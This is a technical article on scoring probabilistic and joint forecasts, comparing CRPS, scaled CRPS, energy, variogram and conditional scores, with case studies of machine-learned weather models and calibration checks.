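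This can decide a ranking. Suppose that model A's distribution is twice as wide as it should be for the calm outcome and correct for the volatile one. Model B is correct for the calm outcome and 30% too narrow for the volatile one. The table shows how far each average score is above its best possible value:

| Model | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, too wide on the calm outcome | 0.0046 | 0.159 | 0.069 |
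| B, too narrow on the volatile outcome | 0.0074 | 0.082 | 0.027 |

The CRPS prefers A, while the other two scores prefer B. The scaled CRPS is Bolin and Wallin's proposal. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, it is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}+\frac12\log\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. The first term measures the error relative to the predicted spread. By itself it would reward very wide predictions, so the logarithm adds a penalty for width. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. In the language of uncertainty curves, it replaces half the Gini mean difference with half its logarithm plus a constant, which is still strictly concave. A small error in the predicted centre or width now costs the same at every scale, if it is the same fraction of the true spread.

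However, the scaled CRPS has a serious drawback for comparing regression with generative models, because it divides by the prediction's spread, which is zero for a point prediction. As a prediction narrows towards a single wrong number, its score grows without limit. The scaled score therefore cannot compare point predictions and distributions on one scale, the advantage that made the CRPS attractive.

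The scaled CRPS can also be very sensitive to outliers when a model is overconfident. Its first term divides the expected distance between a draw from the prediction and the outcome by the expected distance between two independent draws. If a normal prediction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and its mean misses the outcome by 1, that term is about 89, while the CRPS is just under 1. Bolin and Wallin propose limiting this sensitivity by capping all distances at a constant $c$. But a fixed cap protects only against errors that are large in absolute terms, and the capped score again depends on scale.

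Sometimes the volatile cases should count more. Bolin and Wallin give the example of predicting the number of disease cases in each county. Weighting every county equally would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. When the harm from an error is proportional to its absolute size, the ordinary CRPS is the natural choice. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the scaled approach to extremes, where the same choice between scaled and ordinary scores arises.

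To equalise the cases, an evaluator can divide each CRPS by a scale fixed in advance, such as the historical standard deviation at each location. The score remains strictly proper because neither the forecast nor the outcome affects the weight, and it still works for single-number predictions. Dividing by a reference forecast's score on the same case generally makes the result improper, because the reference's score depends on the outcome and so again weights cases by what happened.

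## What does the score miss when several quantities are predicted together?

A weather model predicts temperature, wind and pressure at thousands of places. Developers usually compute the CRPS of each value separately and average the results. This average depends only on the marginal distributions, which describe each quantity by itself. The joint distribution also describes how the quantities vary together, for example whether rain in one town makes rain in the next more likely. Errors in that dependence do not affect the average.

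### The same score for every dependence

Suppose a model predicts $d$ quantities, and let $F_i$ and $G_i$ be the predicted and true CDFs of the $i$-th one. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even if the quantities depend on each other. By the earlier proof for a single quantity, the expected average score therefore exceeds its lowest possible value by

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}(F_i-G_i)^2\,dz$$

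which is zero exactly when every marginal is right. The true joint distribution therefore attains the minimum, which makes the average proper. Every other joint distribution with the same marginals attains it too, so the average is not strictly proper.

Suppose three ensemble members predict 2, 4 and 9 millimetres of rain in one town and the same amounts in the next, so the pairs are (2, 2), (4, 4) and (9, 9). Shuffling the second town's values could give (2, 9), (4, 2) and (9, 4). Each town still has the values 2, 4 and 9, so its score stays the same however much rain falls. But the predicted totals for the two towns change from 4, 8 and 18 millimetres to 11, 6 and 13.

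Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, conclude that forecasters of several quantities cannot rely on single-quantity scores alone. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) can be confusing on this point because it describes a combination of strictly proper marginal scores as strictly proper, which is true only for identifying the marginals. It then notes that such scores cannot identify the correlation structure.

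The same problem arises when the CRPS is used for training. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) considers models that learn marginals and dependence together by maximising a joint likelihood. Replacing that likelihood with the CRPS would remove all the terms that involve dependence. The paper's own model has a separate module for the marginals, so its developers can train that module on the CRPS and leave the rest unchanged.

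### Two correlated quantities

Suppose two quantities each have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is 0.9. A forecaster who predicts each distribution correctly but treats the quantities as independent still gets the best possible expected score, 0.564, on each quantity.

Now suppose a user needs their sum or their difference. The true variance of the sum is 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8 and that of the difference is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, while the forecaster's prediction implies a variance of 2 for both. The expected scores follow from the earlier formula for a normal prediction of the wrong width, applied to the ratio of the predicted to the true standard deviation and multiplied by the true one:

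| Quantity | True standard deviation | Predicted standard deviation | Best expected CRPS | Forecaster's expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 1 | 1 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Sum | 1.949 | 1.414 | 1.100 | 1.124 (2% worse) |
| Difference | 0.447 | 1.414 | 0.252 | 0.386 (53% worse) |

The score for the difference worsens much more because its predicted distribution is more than three times too wide, while the sum's is only 27% too narrow. But the 2% understates the problem with the sum, since the forecaster's 90% interval for it contains the outcome only 77% of the time. She also gives a probability of 0.25% to both quantities being in their highest 5% at once, when the true probability is about 3.2%.

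Errors in a total become more serious as the number of components grows. Suppose 100 standard normal quantities have a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. A forecaster who predicts each distribution correctly but treats the quantities as independent gets the best possible expected CRPS on each one. However, she predicts a standard deviation of 10 for their sum, when the true value is 71. Her expected CRPS for the sum is 29% worse than the best possible, and her 90% interval contains the sum 18% of the time.

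### Who needs the dependence?

A fruit grower who wants to know the chance of frost in her orchard tonight needs only a marginal distribution. A flood forecaster needs the distribution of total rainfall over a river basin, and a grid operator needs the distribution of total output from many wind farms. Someone deciding which of two sites will be windier needs the distribution of the difference between their wind speeds.

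Trajectories also depend on the joint distribution, which the marginals don't determine. If each of the next five days has a 10% chance of extreme heat, the chance of five such days in a row is 1 in 100,000 if the days are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if hot days always come together.

Physical consistency matters even to users who never add or subtract predicted quantities. Pressure differences between neighbouring places drive the wind, so a map that combines plausible pressures from different scenarios can imply winds that no real weather system would produce.

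### A weather model trained only on marginals

Some models trained on the averaged CRPS still predict dependence well. The strongest example is FGN (functional generative network), a Google DeepMind weather model. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained it on the fair CRPS of two members, averaged over every location, variable and height.

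FGN forecasts 84 maps at a time, each with about a million grid points, for a total of roughly 87 million values. All the randomness in a forecast step comes from 32 numbers:

1. The model draws 32 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. The network converts them into scales and offsets for its normalisation layers, which adjust the internal values of the network.
3. It applies the same scales and offsets at every location on the globe.
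4. A single pass through the network then produces all 84 maps, six hours ahead of the input.

To continue the forecast, the model takes these maps as input and draws 32 new numbers for each ensemble member. Changing the scales and offsets is equivalent to slightly changing the network's weights, so each member comes from a slightly different version of the same function. Alet and colleagues also trained four separate networks, which contribute 14 members each to a 56-member ensemble.

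They compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier diffusion model from DeepMind. GenCast's training objective covers the joint distribution of the next weather state, so it should have an advantage wherever dependence matters. On forecasts for 2023, however, FGN had the better average CRPS for all of these quantities:

| Quantity scored | FGN's average improvement |
|---|---|
| Values at single locations | 6.5% |
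| Averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km wide | 8.7% |
| Maxima over the same areas | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, computed from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

Geopotential is closely related to the height of a pressure level, and the difference in geopotential between two levels matters for predicting tropical cyclones. FGN's gains were largest at short lead times, at 10.4% for wind speed and 15.6% for this difference, and fell to 1–2% at long lead times. FGN predicted cyclone tracks three to five and a half days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did with one day less lead time.

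These percentages do not measure the dependence alone, because a model with better marginals will usually predict area averages better too. But they are strong evidence that FGN captures at least some of the dependence between neighbouring locations. If it had treated the locations as independent, its distributions for area averages would have been far too narrow, as in the example with 100 quantities, and it would have been unlikely to beat GenCast on them.

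FGN also had advantages unrelated to its loss. It is a larger model, it combines four networks, and its final training stage covers up to eight successive forecast steps. In that stage, the marginal loss can indirectly penalize unrealistic dependence, because an unrealistic map at one step can cause errors at single locations in later steps.

Alet and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version of FGN that used one network of GenCast's size and GenCast's 12-hour step, and was trained only on single steps. It improved on GenCast by an average of 2.7% at single locations, and still generally did better on area averages, area maxima and the two derived quantities. Training it on several steps raised the single-location improvement to 4%. More than half of FGN's 6.5% gain therefore came from features the simpler version left out, but FGN's realistic joint structure did not depend on them.

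### Why 32 numbers can produce a coherent map

Alet and colleagues state that optimising the CRPS of the marginals "does not guarantee good joint distributions". They note that separate models for each location could each minimise their own CRPS and still miss every spatial correlation. They speculate that FGN succeeds because its architecture rules out such solutions. The model has only 32 random numbers for 87 million values, so it cannot vary each location independently, and the easiest way to get all the marginals right may be to learn how the locations are related.

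Suppose a model has a single standard normal noise number $\varepsilon$ and must output two standard normal quantities. The simplest solutions are to output $\varepsilon$ twice, or $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. Both get a perfect marginal score, but the first gives a correlation of 1 and the second −1.

If the true correlation is 0.9, outputting $\varepsilon$ twice is clearly better. The predicted sum is almost exactly right, but the predicted difference is always zero, so the score for the difference is 41% worse than the best possible. Outputting $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ makes the score for the sum 41% worse and roughly doubles the score for the difference. The loss is the same for both solutions, so any tendency to learn one rather than the other must come from the network, for instance because it applies the same computation to neighbouring places with similar weather.

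Too little noise can also create false dependence. Some of FGN's humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh on which the network processes the data. Alet and colleagues suspect that the architecture constrains the output too tightly and that using slightly more than 32 noise numbers might help. *Vernier* describes another option, in which the model multiplies the noise by features of the local weather, so one draw has different effects in different places.

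The marginal score is also a poor guide to whether training has succeeded. One of the original four networks sometimes produced unstable forecasts. Alet and colleagues discovered this from the power spectra of its maps and replaced the network with a newly trained one. About 0.1% of the stripped-down model's forecasts were also unstable at 15 days, but the researchers found no unstable forecasts from the version trained over several steps.

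Google has built FGN into a product, and its *WeatherNext 2* announcement presents learning "joints" from marginals as the main novelty. A successor, *WeatherNext 3*, produces hourly forecasts and predicts surface weather on a finer grid.

Models other than FGN have also succeeded. *STIPP* (2026), which describes a model that corrects weather forecasts for stations in the French Alps, cites mounting evidence that weather models trained on marginals perform well, though there is no fundamental guarantee that they will. It also warns that this evidence may not carry over to STIPP, which predicts the whole time series directly. Most of the other models forecast one step at a time from their own output, which links successive times.

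### Scoring the waves in a map

Another approach adds a term to the CRPS that is sensitive to dependence between the quantities. In January 2026, NVIDIA researchers presented ATLAS, a family of weather models that includes one trained this way. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on the CRPS alone capture large-scale patterns but have too little energy at fine scales. They base this claim on an earlier study by Shokar, Kerswell and Haynes of simulated jet streams.

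A spherical harmonic transform writes a map of the globe as a sum of waves of different lengths. Each wave has a coefficient whose magnitude gives the wave's strength, here called its energy. Each coefficient depends on the values at all locations, so its distribution depends on how those values vary together.

For a map with only two points, the long wave is the sum of the two values and the short wave is their difference, apart from constant factors. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the independent prediction gives the difference a variance of 2 instead of 0.2, which is ten times the correct fine-scale energy. A prediction with a correlation of 1 has no fine-scale energy. Both predictions have perfect marginals, so a model trained on the CRPS can produce too much fine-scale energy or too little.

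The spectral CRPS applies the ordinary score to the magnitudes of these coefficients. For two members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$, define

$$c(x_1,x_2;y)=|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|$$

which is twice the fair CRPS. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two predicted maps, $r$ is the true map and $\mathcal{S}$ is the transform, the training loss is

$$c(f_1,f_2;r)+\lambda\,c\bigl(|\mathcal{S}f_1|,|\mathcal{S}f_2|;|\mathcal{S}r|\bigr)$$

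summed over locations in the first term and over waves in the second, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the spectral term. In ATLAS, the maps show the change in the weather over six hours. The magnitudes contain no information about where the crests of the waves lie, so only the first term penalises a storm in the wrong place. The combined loss is still not strictly proper for the joint distribution, because it scores each location and each wave separately.

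Kossaifi and colleagues report that the spectral term stabilised training and allowed them to use 3,328 noise numbers, about a hundred times as many as FGN. They compared their models with GenCast on 28 starting dates in 2020. The CRPS-trained version was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better mainly at 8 to 10 days. It took 3.3 seconds for each forecast step, compared with about 140 for GenCast.

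The most accurate ATLAS model, however, generates forecasts by a process similar to diffusion and does not use the CRPS in training. The CRPS-trained version's ensembles were too narrow despite the spectral term. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that, during training, the part of the loss that reduces error dominates the part that spreads the members apart.

### Training with and without a spectral term

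McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, using a model from the Allen Institute for AI that simulates weather and climate in daily steps. They trained one version with a loss that gives a weight of 0.9 to the CRPS at single locations and 0.1 to a spectral term, then another on the CRPS alone. The spectral term applies the energy score, which extends the CRPS to vectors, to each wave's coefficient, so it is sensitive to the waves' positions as well as their strength.

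| Measure | With spectral term | CRPS alone |
|---|---|---|
| Error in 10-year average temperature near the surface (K) | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Error in 10-year average precipitation (mm per day) | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble spread divided by error, day 5 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.93 |
| Ensemble spread divided by error, day 15 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.75–0.89 |

The model trained on the CRPS alone had too much energy at fine scales, the opposite of the problem that Kossaifi and colleagues describe. Its maps of pressure-level height were visibly noisy after one day. Because the model uses each day's output as the next day's input, the noise spread to all its variables. It therefore also degraded averages at single locations, which matter even to users with no interest in dependence.

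Without a spectral loss, *Vernier*'s wind maps had the same surplus of energy, at scales between 200 metres and 3.2 kilometres, and boundaries in the network's input data appeared as boundaries in the wind. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) adds a spectral CRPS to a regional model with a 2.5-kilometre grid. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) applies the CRPS to the logarithm of the energy in the waves and reports more realistic spectra.

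All models with the right marginals reach the same minimum of the marginal score, so the score does not explain why one model has too much fine detail, another too little and FGN nearly the right amount. The good joint structure came from the architecture in FGN and from the added loss term in ACE2.5.

Experiments at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts support this conclusion. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* compares twelve training losses for smaller versions of the AIFS-CRPS model. The ordinary CRPS constrained fine-scale variation poorly, and every loss that explicitly treated different spatial scales made the maps more realistic. Two of the most successful losses each added a CRPS term, one for the magnitudes of the waves and the other for the differences between neighbouring grid points.

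The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the type of loss. A spectral term with equal weights only partly improved the fine scales. When the researchers gave the weaker waves more weight, the spectra looked very similar to those from losses that split each map into several scales. They set these weights roughly, based on the size of the variations in the data. They also warn that larger models or longer training could reduce the differences between losses. The centre's operational ensemble model now trains on a CRPS computed separately at several scales.

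## Which scores can judge a joint prediction?

The average of separate CRPS values does not reflect how the quantities depend on each other. A score for a joint prediction has to compare whole vectors, or at least quantities computed from several components together.

### The energy score

The energy score replaces the absolute difference in the CRPS with the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between vectors:

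$$\mathrm{ES}(F,\mathbf y)=\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf X-\mathbf y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf X-\mathbf X'\|$$

Here $\mathbf y$ is the vector of observed values, and $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf X'$ are independent draws from the joint predictive distribution $F$. With a single quantity, the distance is the absolute difference and the energy score is the CRPS. A point prediction has no spread, so its energy score is its distance from the outcome. Predicted distributions and point predictions of vectors can therefore be scored on one scale, an advantage that *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) points out. If the components have different units, an analyst should first divide each by a fixed scale factor, because otherwise the component with the largest numbers dominates the score.

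The score is strictly proper for joint distributions with a finite mean. The one-to-two bound still holds, where the best point prediction is now the point with the lowest expected distance to the outcome.

In the two-town example, the original ensemble predicts rainfall of (2, 2), (4, 4) and (9, 9) millimetres, and the shuffled one predicts (2, 9), (4, 2) and (9, 4). If 5 millimetres fall in both towns, the original ensemble has an energy score of 1.571 and the shuffled one has a worse score of 1.732.

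The difference is small because dependence affects the energy score only through the square root that turns squared distances into distances before averaging. The squared distance between a draw and the outcome is a sum over components, so its expected value depends only on the marginals.

### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed a score that compares differences between components directly:

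$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,\mathbf y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\bigl(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\bigr)^2$$

The power $p$ is often 0.5, and the weights $w_{ij}$ let an analyst emphasise some pairs, such as neighbouring places. If 5 millimetres fall in both towns, the observed difference is zero. With $p=0.5$ and equal weights, the original ensemble scores 0 and the shuffled one scores 8.8.

Each term is the squared error of a predicted average, and its expected value is lowest when that average is right. The true distribution gets every average right, so the score is proper. But any other distribution with the same averages gets the same score, so it is not strictly proper. For example, adding 100 millimetres to every prediction in both towns leaves the score unchanged.

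With only two quantities, a point prediction can also get the same variogram score as the true distribution if its two values are the right distance apart. The score therefore can't reliably detect a collapsed posterior, and it doesn't put point predictions and distributions on a meaningful common scale.

### Scoring totals, patches and conditionals

Another approach is to calculate a quantity of interest from each ensemble member and from the outcome, then apply the CRPS to that quantity. Pic and colleagues show that the resulting score is always proper, whether the quantity is a total, a maximum or the share of locations above a threshold. It is generally not strictly proper for the joint distribution because a total, for example, doesn't determine its components.

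CRPS-Sum, which is popular in machine learning for time series, applies the CRPS to the sum of all the series. If two series always cancel out, their sum is always zero, and a forecaster who predicts zero for both gets a perfect score. The penalty for ignoring a correlation also depends strongly on its sign. For two standard normal quantities, ignoring a correlation of −0.8 raises the expected score by 23%, but ignoring a correlation of 0.8 raises it by only 2%.

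*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on daily exchange rates for eight countries. It compared a trained model, GP-Copula, with two trivial ones. The first predicts the average of the eight countries' latest rates for every country, and the second repeats each country's own latest rate. Both add a little random noise.

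| Model | CRPS-Sum | Average CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same value for every country | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each country's latest rate | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first trivial model has a better CRPS-Sum than GP-Copula, although its average CRPS is 48 times as high. Its eight predictions add up to the correct latest total, so its errors for individual countries cancel out. The second trivial model beats GP-Copula on all three scores, which shows a weakness in GP-Copula rather than in CRPS-Sum.

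An analyst can also apply the energy score to small patches of a map and average the results. Pic and colleagues tested this on simulated maps of 20 by 20 points, with forecasts that had correct marginals but the wrong spatial structure. The energy score of the whole map did not significantly distinguish forecasts that were too smooth or too rough from the true distribution. The patch version distinguished them at every patch size they tried, although the variogram score was more sensitive.

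*Scoring rule nets* introduces conditional CRPS, which scores the predicted distribution of one quantity, then the predicted distribution of a second given the observed value of the first. If every further quantity is conditioned on all the earlier ones, the score is strictly proper for continuous distributions with finite means. The paper's neural networks use a simpler version that conditions on one quantity at a time, which avoids unstable calculations with large matrices.

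Conditional CRPS needs a formula for the conditional distributions, which exists for normal mixtures and several other families. The score does not apply directly to an ensemble, such as samples from a diffusion model, because usually no member's first value exactly equals the observed one. It also does not suit point predictions, which have no conditional distribution given any value other than the predicted one.

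The scores respond very differently to the same mistake. Suppose again that two standard normal quantities have a correlation of 0.9 and a forecaster treats them as independent:

| Score | Increase in the expected score |
|---|---|
| Average CRPS | 0% |
| CRPS of the sum | 2% |
| Energy score | 4% |
| Conditional CRPS | 39% |
| CRPS of the difference | 53% |
| Variogram score, $p=0.5$ | 336% |

### Is the energy score too insensitive to correlation?

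Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, argued that small percentages like the 4% above are a serious weakness. For normal distributions, they calculated how much a forecaster's expected energy score rises when her marginals are correct but she ignores dependence. If two quantities are perfectly correlated, treating them as independent raises the expected score by only 7.4%. The increase grows with more quantities but stays below 15%. If the true correlation is 0.8, predicting 0.4 raises the expected score by less than 2%.

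Scheuerer and Hamill also found that the energy score has limited ability to distinguish correct from incorrect correlations. The variogram score did so much more clearly in their simulations, and wind-speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado supported this result.

*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* disputes the use of percentages, because how easily an increase can be detected depends on how much it varies from case to case as well as on its size. Ziel and Berk used the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. They repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 cases and 16,384 draws per case. The last column of the table gives the predicted correlations for which the statistic reached about 4, well above the usual threshold of 2 for significance.

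| Score | Increase when the true correlation is −0.8 and the predicted one 0.3 | Clearly detected when the true correlation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 5% | −0.5 or lower, 0.4 or higher |
| Variogram score, $p=1$ | 25% | −0.5 or lower, 0.6 or higher |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | About 175% | −0.4 or lower, 0.4 or higher |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score is the logarithmic score of a normal distribution with the prediction's mean and covariance, so it is ideal for this experiment. The energy score detected errors almost as well, although its percentage changes were much smaller. Ziel and Berk also tried a new score that combines the CRPS with an energy score for the dependence alone. It raised the 5% in the table to about 12%, but its Diebold–Mariano statistics were lower than the energy score's.

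They then adapted Scheuerer and Hamill's experiment. They chose six errors in the mean, variance or correlation that all reduced the likelihood equally. With 256 cases, the energy score's average statistic was between about 3 and 8 for every error. The variogram score could not detect an equal shift in both means, as expected from its formula.

So the energy score can still be useful for detecting wrong correlations, despite the small percentages. But Ziel and Berk's two experiments had only two quantities and thousands of draws per case. Pinson and Tastu mention a wind-power problem with 645 quantities, where computing the energy score took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores, even with only ten draws per case.

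### How many samples and test cases?

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often each score detects an error when data are limited. They created 19 kinds of error and sized each so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time with 30 test cases. A score that was insensitive to an error would still signal one 5% of the time by chance.

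The table shows the detection rates for five of these errors, averaged over different numbers of quantities. Each rate uses the most favourable number of draws. The rates for the CRPS and the energy score also use the better of two implementations.

| Error in the prediction | Average CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
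| All distributions too narrow | 57% | 61% | 78% | 31% |
| Correlation between all quantities missing | 9% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlation within separate pairs missing | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| A mode missing | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

No score detects missing correlations reliably. The Dawid–Sebastiani score does best, but the simulated data are normal, which favors it, and the score fails when the prediction lacks a mode. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of test cases to match the logarithmic score at detecting missing correlations.

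The number of draws also matters. The CRPS and the energy score detected wrong means well when there were more draws than quantities, but less than 20% of the time when there were fewer. Many published comparisons use fewer draws than quantities. For example, a popular electricity benchmark has 8,880 quantities and seven test cases, and researchers typically use 100 to 1,000 draws.

These rates are for errors that even the logarithmic score sometimes misses. Larger errors can be much easier to detect. Marcotte and colleagues fitted a model to solar-power data with 9,864 quantities, treated it as the truth and introduced errors that would reduce a power company's profit. With 30 cases and 100 draws, the energy and variogram scores always detected the removal of all correlations, while the CRPS detected it 5% of the time, no better than chance. When they instead added a constant to every quantity,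 the CRPS always detected the change, the energy score detected it 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%.

### A sea-level model with positive and negative skill

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found that a trained model can do well on either the CRPS or the variogram score and badly on the other. They built a small diffusion model that predicts weekly sea levels, measured as departures from the seasonal average, at eight tide gauges along the US East Coast. It predicts all eight values together from 131 inputs that summarise recent ocean and atmospheric conditions.

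The model was trained on data from 1993 to 2018 and tested on 184 starting dates between 2022 and 2025, with 500 ensemble members for each. The sea levels came from a reconstruction that combines a physical model with observations. The zero-skill reference was 500 draws from past sea levels in the same calendar week.

The model's CRPS skill was positive at all four lead times (2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks). Its energy-score skill was positive at 2 and 4 weeks and slightly negative at 8 and 12 weeks, where it did not differ significantly from zero. Its variogram skill was negative at every lead time, so by that score the historical draws were better.

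To isolate the dependence, Howard and Barnes shuffled each station's values across the ensemble members, as in the two-town example, and did the same to the historical draws. Shuffling worsened the model's energy score a little, and only slightly more than it worsened the score of the historical draws. It worsened the model's variogram score much more than that of the historical draws. The model had therefore learned some useful dependence, even though its overall variogram skill was negative.

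Howard and Barnes attribute the negative skill to a wrong joint distribution, but their shuffling test suggests that the marginals also contribute. The model already scored worse than the historical draws, and shuffling worsened its score more, so the gap widened. Neither shuffled ensemble has any dependence, so the remaining gap must come from the marginals. The variogram score compares differences between stations, which also depend on each station's predicted mean and spread.

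The model did worst on the difference in sea level between Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, where sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes suggest that the model correlates them too strongly. But if sea level varies equally at both stations, the standard deviation of the difference is a fifth of that at either station, so small separate errors in the two predicted means could also produce a poor variogram score.

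### More training data and other models

Howard and Barnes then tested whether more data would help, using a version of Lorenz '96 with 40 variables. They trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 249,000 time steps, equivalent to 0.7 to 170 years of weather. Each model produced 20 members for each of 500 starting states.

At a lead time equivalent to five days, CRPS and variogram skill both rose with more data, but variogram skill remained significantly lower. At ten days, CRPS skill rose but variogram skill stayed near zero. At 15 days, both were near zero. A linear regression with normally distributed errors gave the same pattern, so the gap is not specific to diffusion models.

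At five days, they also compared the diffusion model with two other kinds of ensemble. One ran the true Lorenz equations from slightly different starting states. The other did the same with a deterministic emulator, a neural network trained to imitate the equations.

| Ensemble | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| True equations, very small differences at the start | 1.02 |
| True equations, same spread as the diffusion model | 0.91 |
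| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Deterministic emulator | 0.42–0.58 |

Howard and Barnes conclude that the gap comes from learning the dynamics from data, not from ensemble forecasting in general. But the ratio is hard to interpret, because it also varies between perfect forecasters. Suppose that two independent quantities are normally distributed and that the input explains the same share of each one's variance. A forecaster who uses that input perfectly has these expected skills:

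| Share of variance explained | CRPS skill | Variogram skill, $p=0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 29% | 18% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 68% | 70% | 1.03 |

A model that extracts less information can therefore have a lower ratio even if its joint distribution is correct given the information it uses. This could explain part of the gap in the Lorenz experiments, including the near-zero variogram skill at ten days. It does not explain the sea-level model's negative skill, because perfect use of any input never gives negative expected skill.

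The comparison also favours the ensemble that runs the true equations, because those equations generated the data. No physics-based weather model has that advantage. The neural networks were small (the sea-level network has three hidden layers), and Howard and Barnes did not test a large weather model. FGN's good results for area averages suggest that not all learned models fail this way.

### Checking whether joint posteriors are calibrated

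Scores compare models, but a scientist who infers several parameters from data may also want to know whether a model's posterior samples are calibrated. Simulation-based calibration tests this with simulated cases:

1. Draw parameters from the prior, which is their distribution before any data are observed.
2. Simulate data from those parameters, and let the model produce posterior samples from the data.
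3. For each parameter, count how many samples are below the true value.
4. Repeat this many times. If the model is right, every possible count is equally likely.

The usual version checks one parameter at a time, so it can miss errors in how the parameters depend on each other. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the forecaster who assumes independence passes the check for both quantities. The scientist can detect her mistake by ranking a quantity that combines the two, such as their difference. The middle half of her predicted distribution for the difference would contain 97% of the true values, when it should contain only 50%. Pic and colleagues describe the same approach for weather forecasts, where analysts reduce each map to a single number and then check its ranks.

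Another method, TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), uses all the parameters together. For each simulated case, the scientist picks a reference point and finds the share of posterior samples that are closer to it than the true parameters are. If the posterior is right, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over many cases. For example, the share should be below 0.3 in 30% of them.

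Both methods can pass a model that has undergone conditional collapse, meaning that it always samples from the prior. Its samples and the true parameters then come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. The TARP shares are also uniform if the reference points do not depend on the data. Reference points that vary with the data can expose such a model, as can ranking a quantity that involves both the parameters and the data. Computing a proper score on the same cases is another safeguard.

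### Choosing a score

If a user knows which quantity she needs, such as total rainfall over a river basin, the CRPS of that quantity is the most direct choice. She should also check the CRPS of the individual components, since errors can cancel in a total.

The energy score is the natural extension of the CRPS for ranking regression and generative models on a whole vector. It works best with many test cases and more draws than predicted quantities. For large maps, averaging the score over patches can make errors in local structure easier to detect, but this ignores dependence between distant places.

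The variogram score is more useful as a diagnostic for differences between components, alongside the CRPS, which detects the shared shifts that the variogram score misses. For models that provide a density, such as normalizing flows and mixture networks, the logarithmic score is usually the most powerful for detecting errors in the joint distribution. For models with known conditional distributions, conditional CRPS is an alternative that is less sensitive to outliers.
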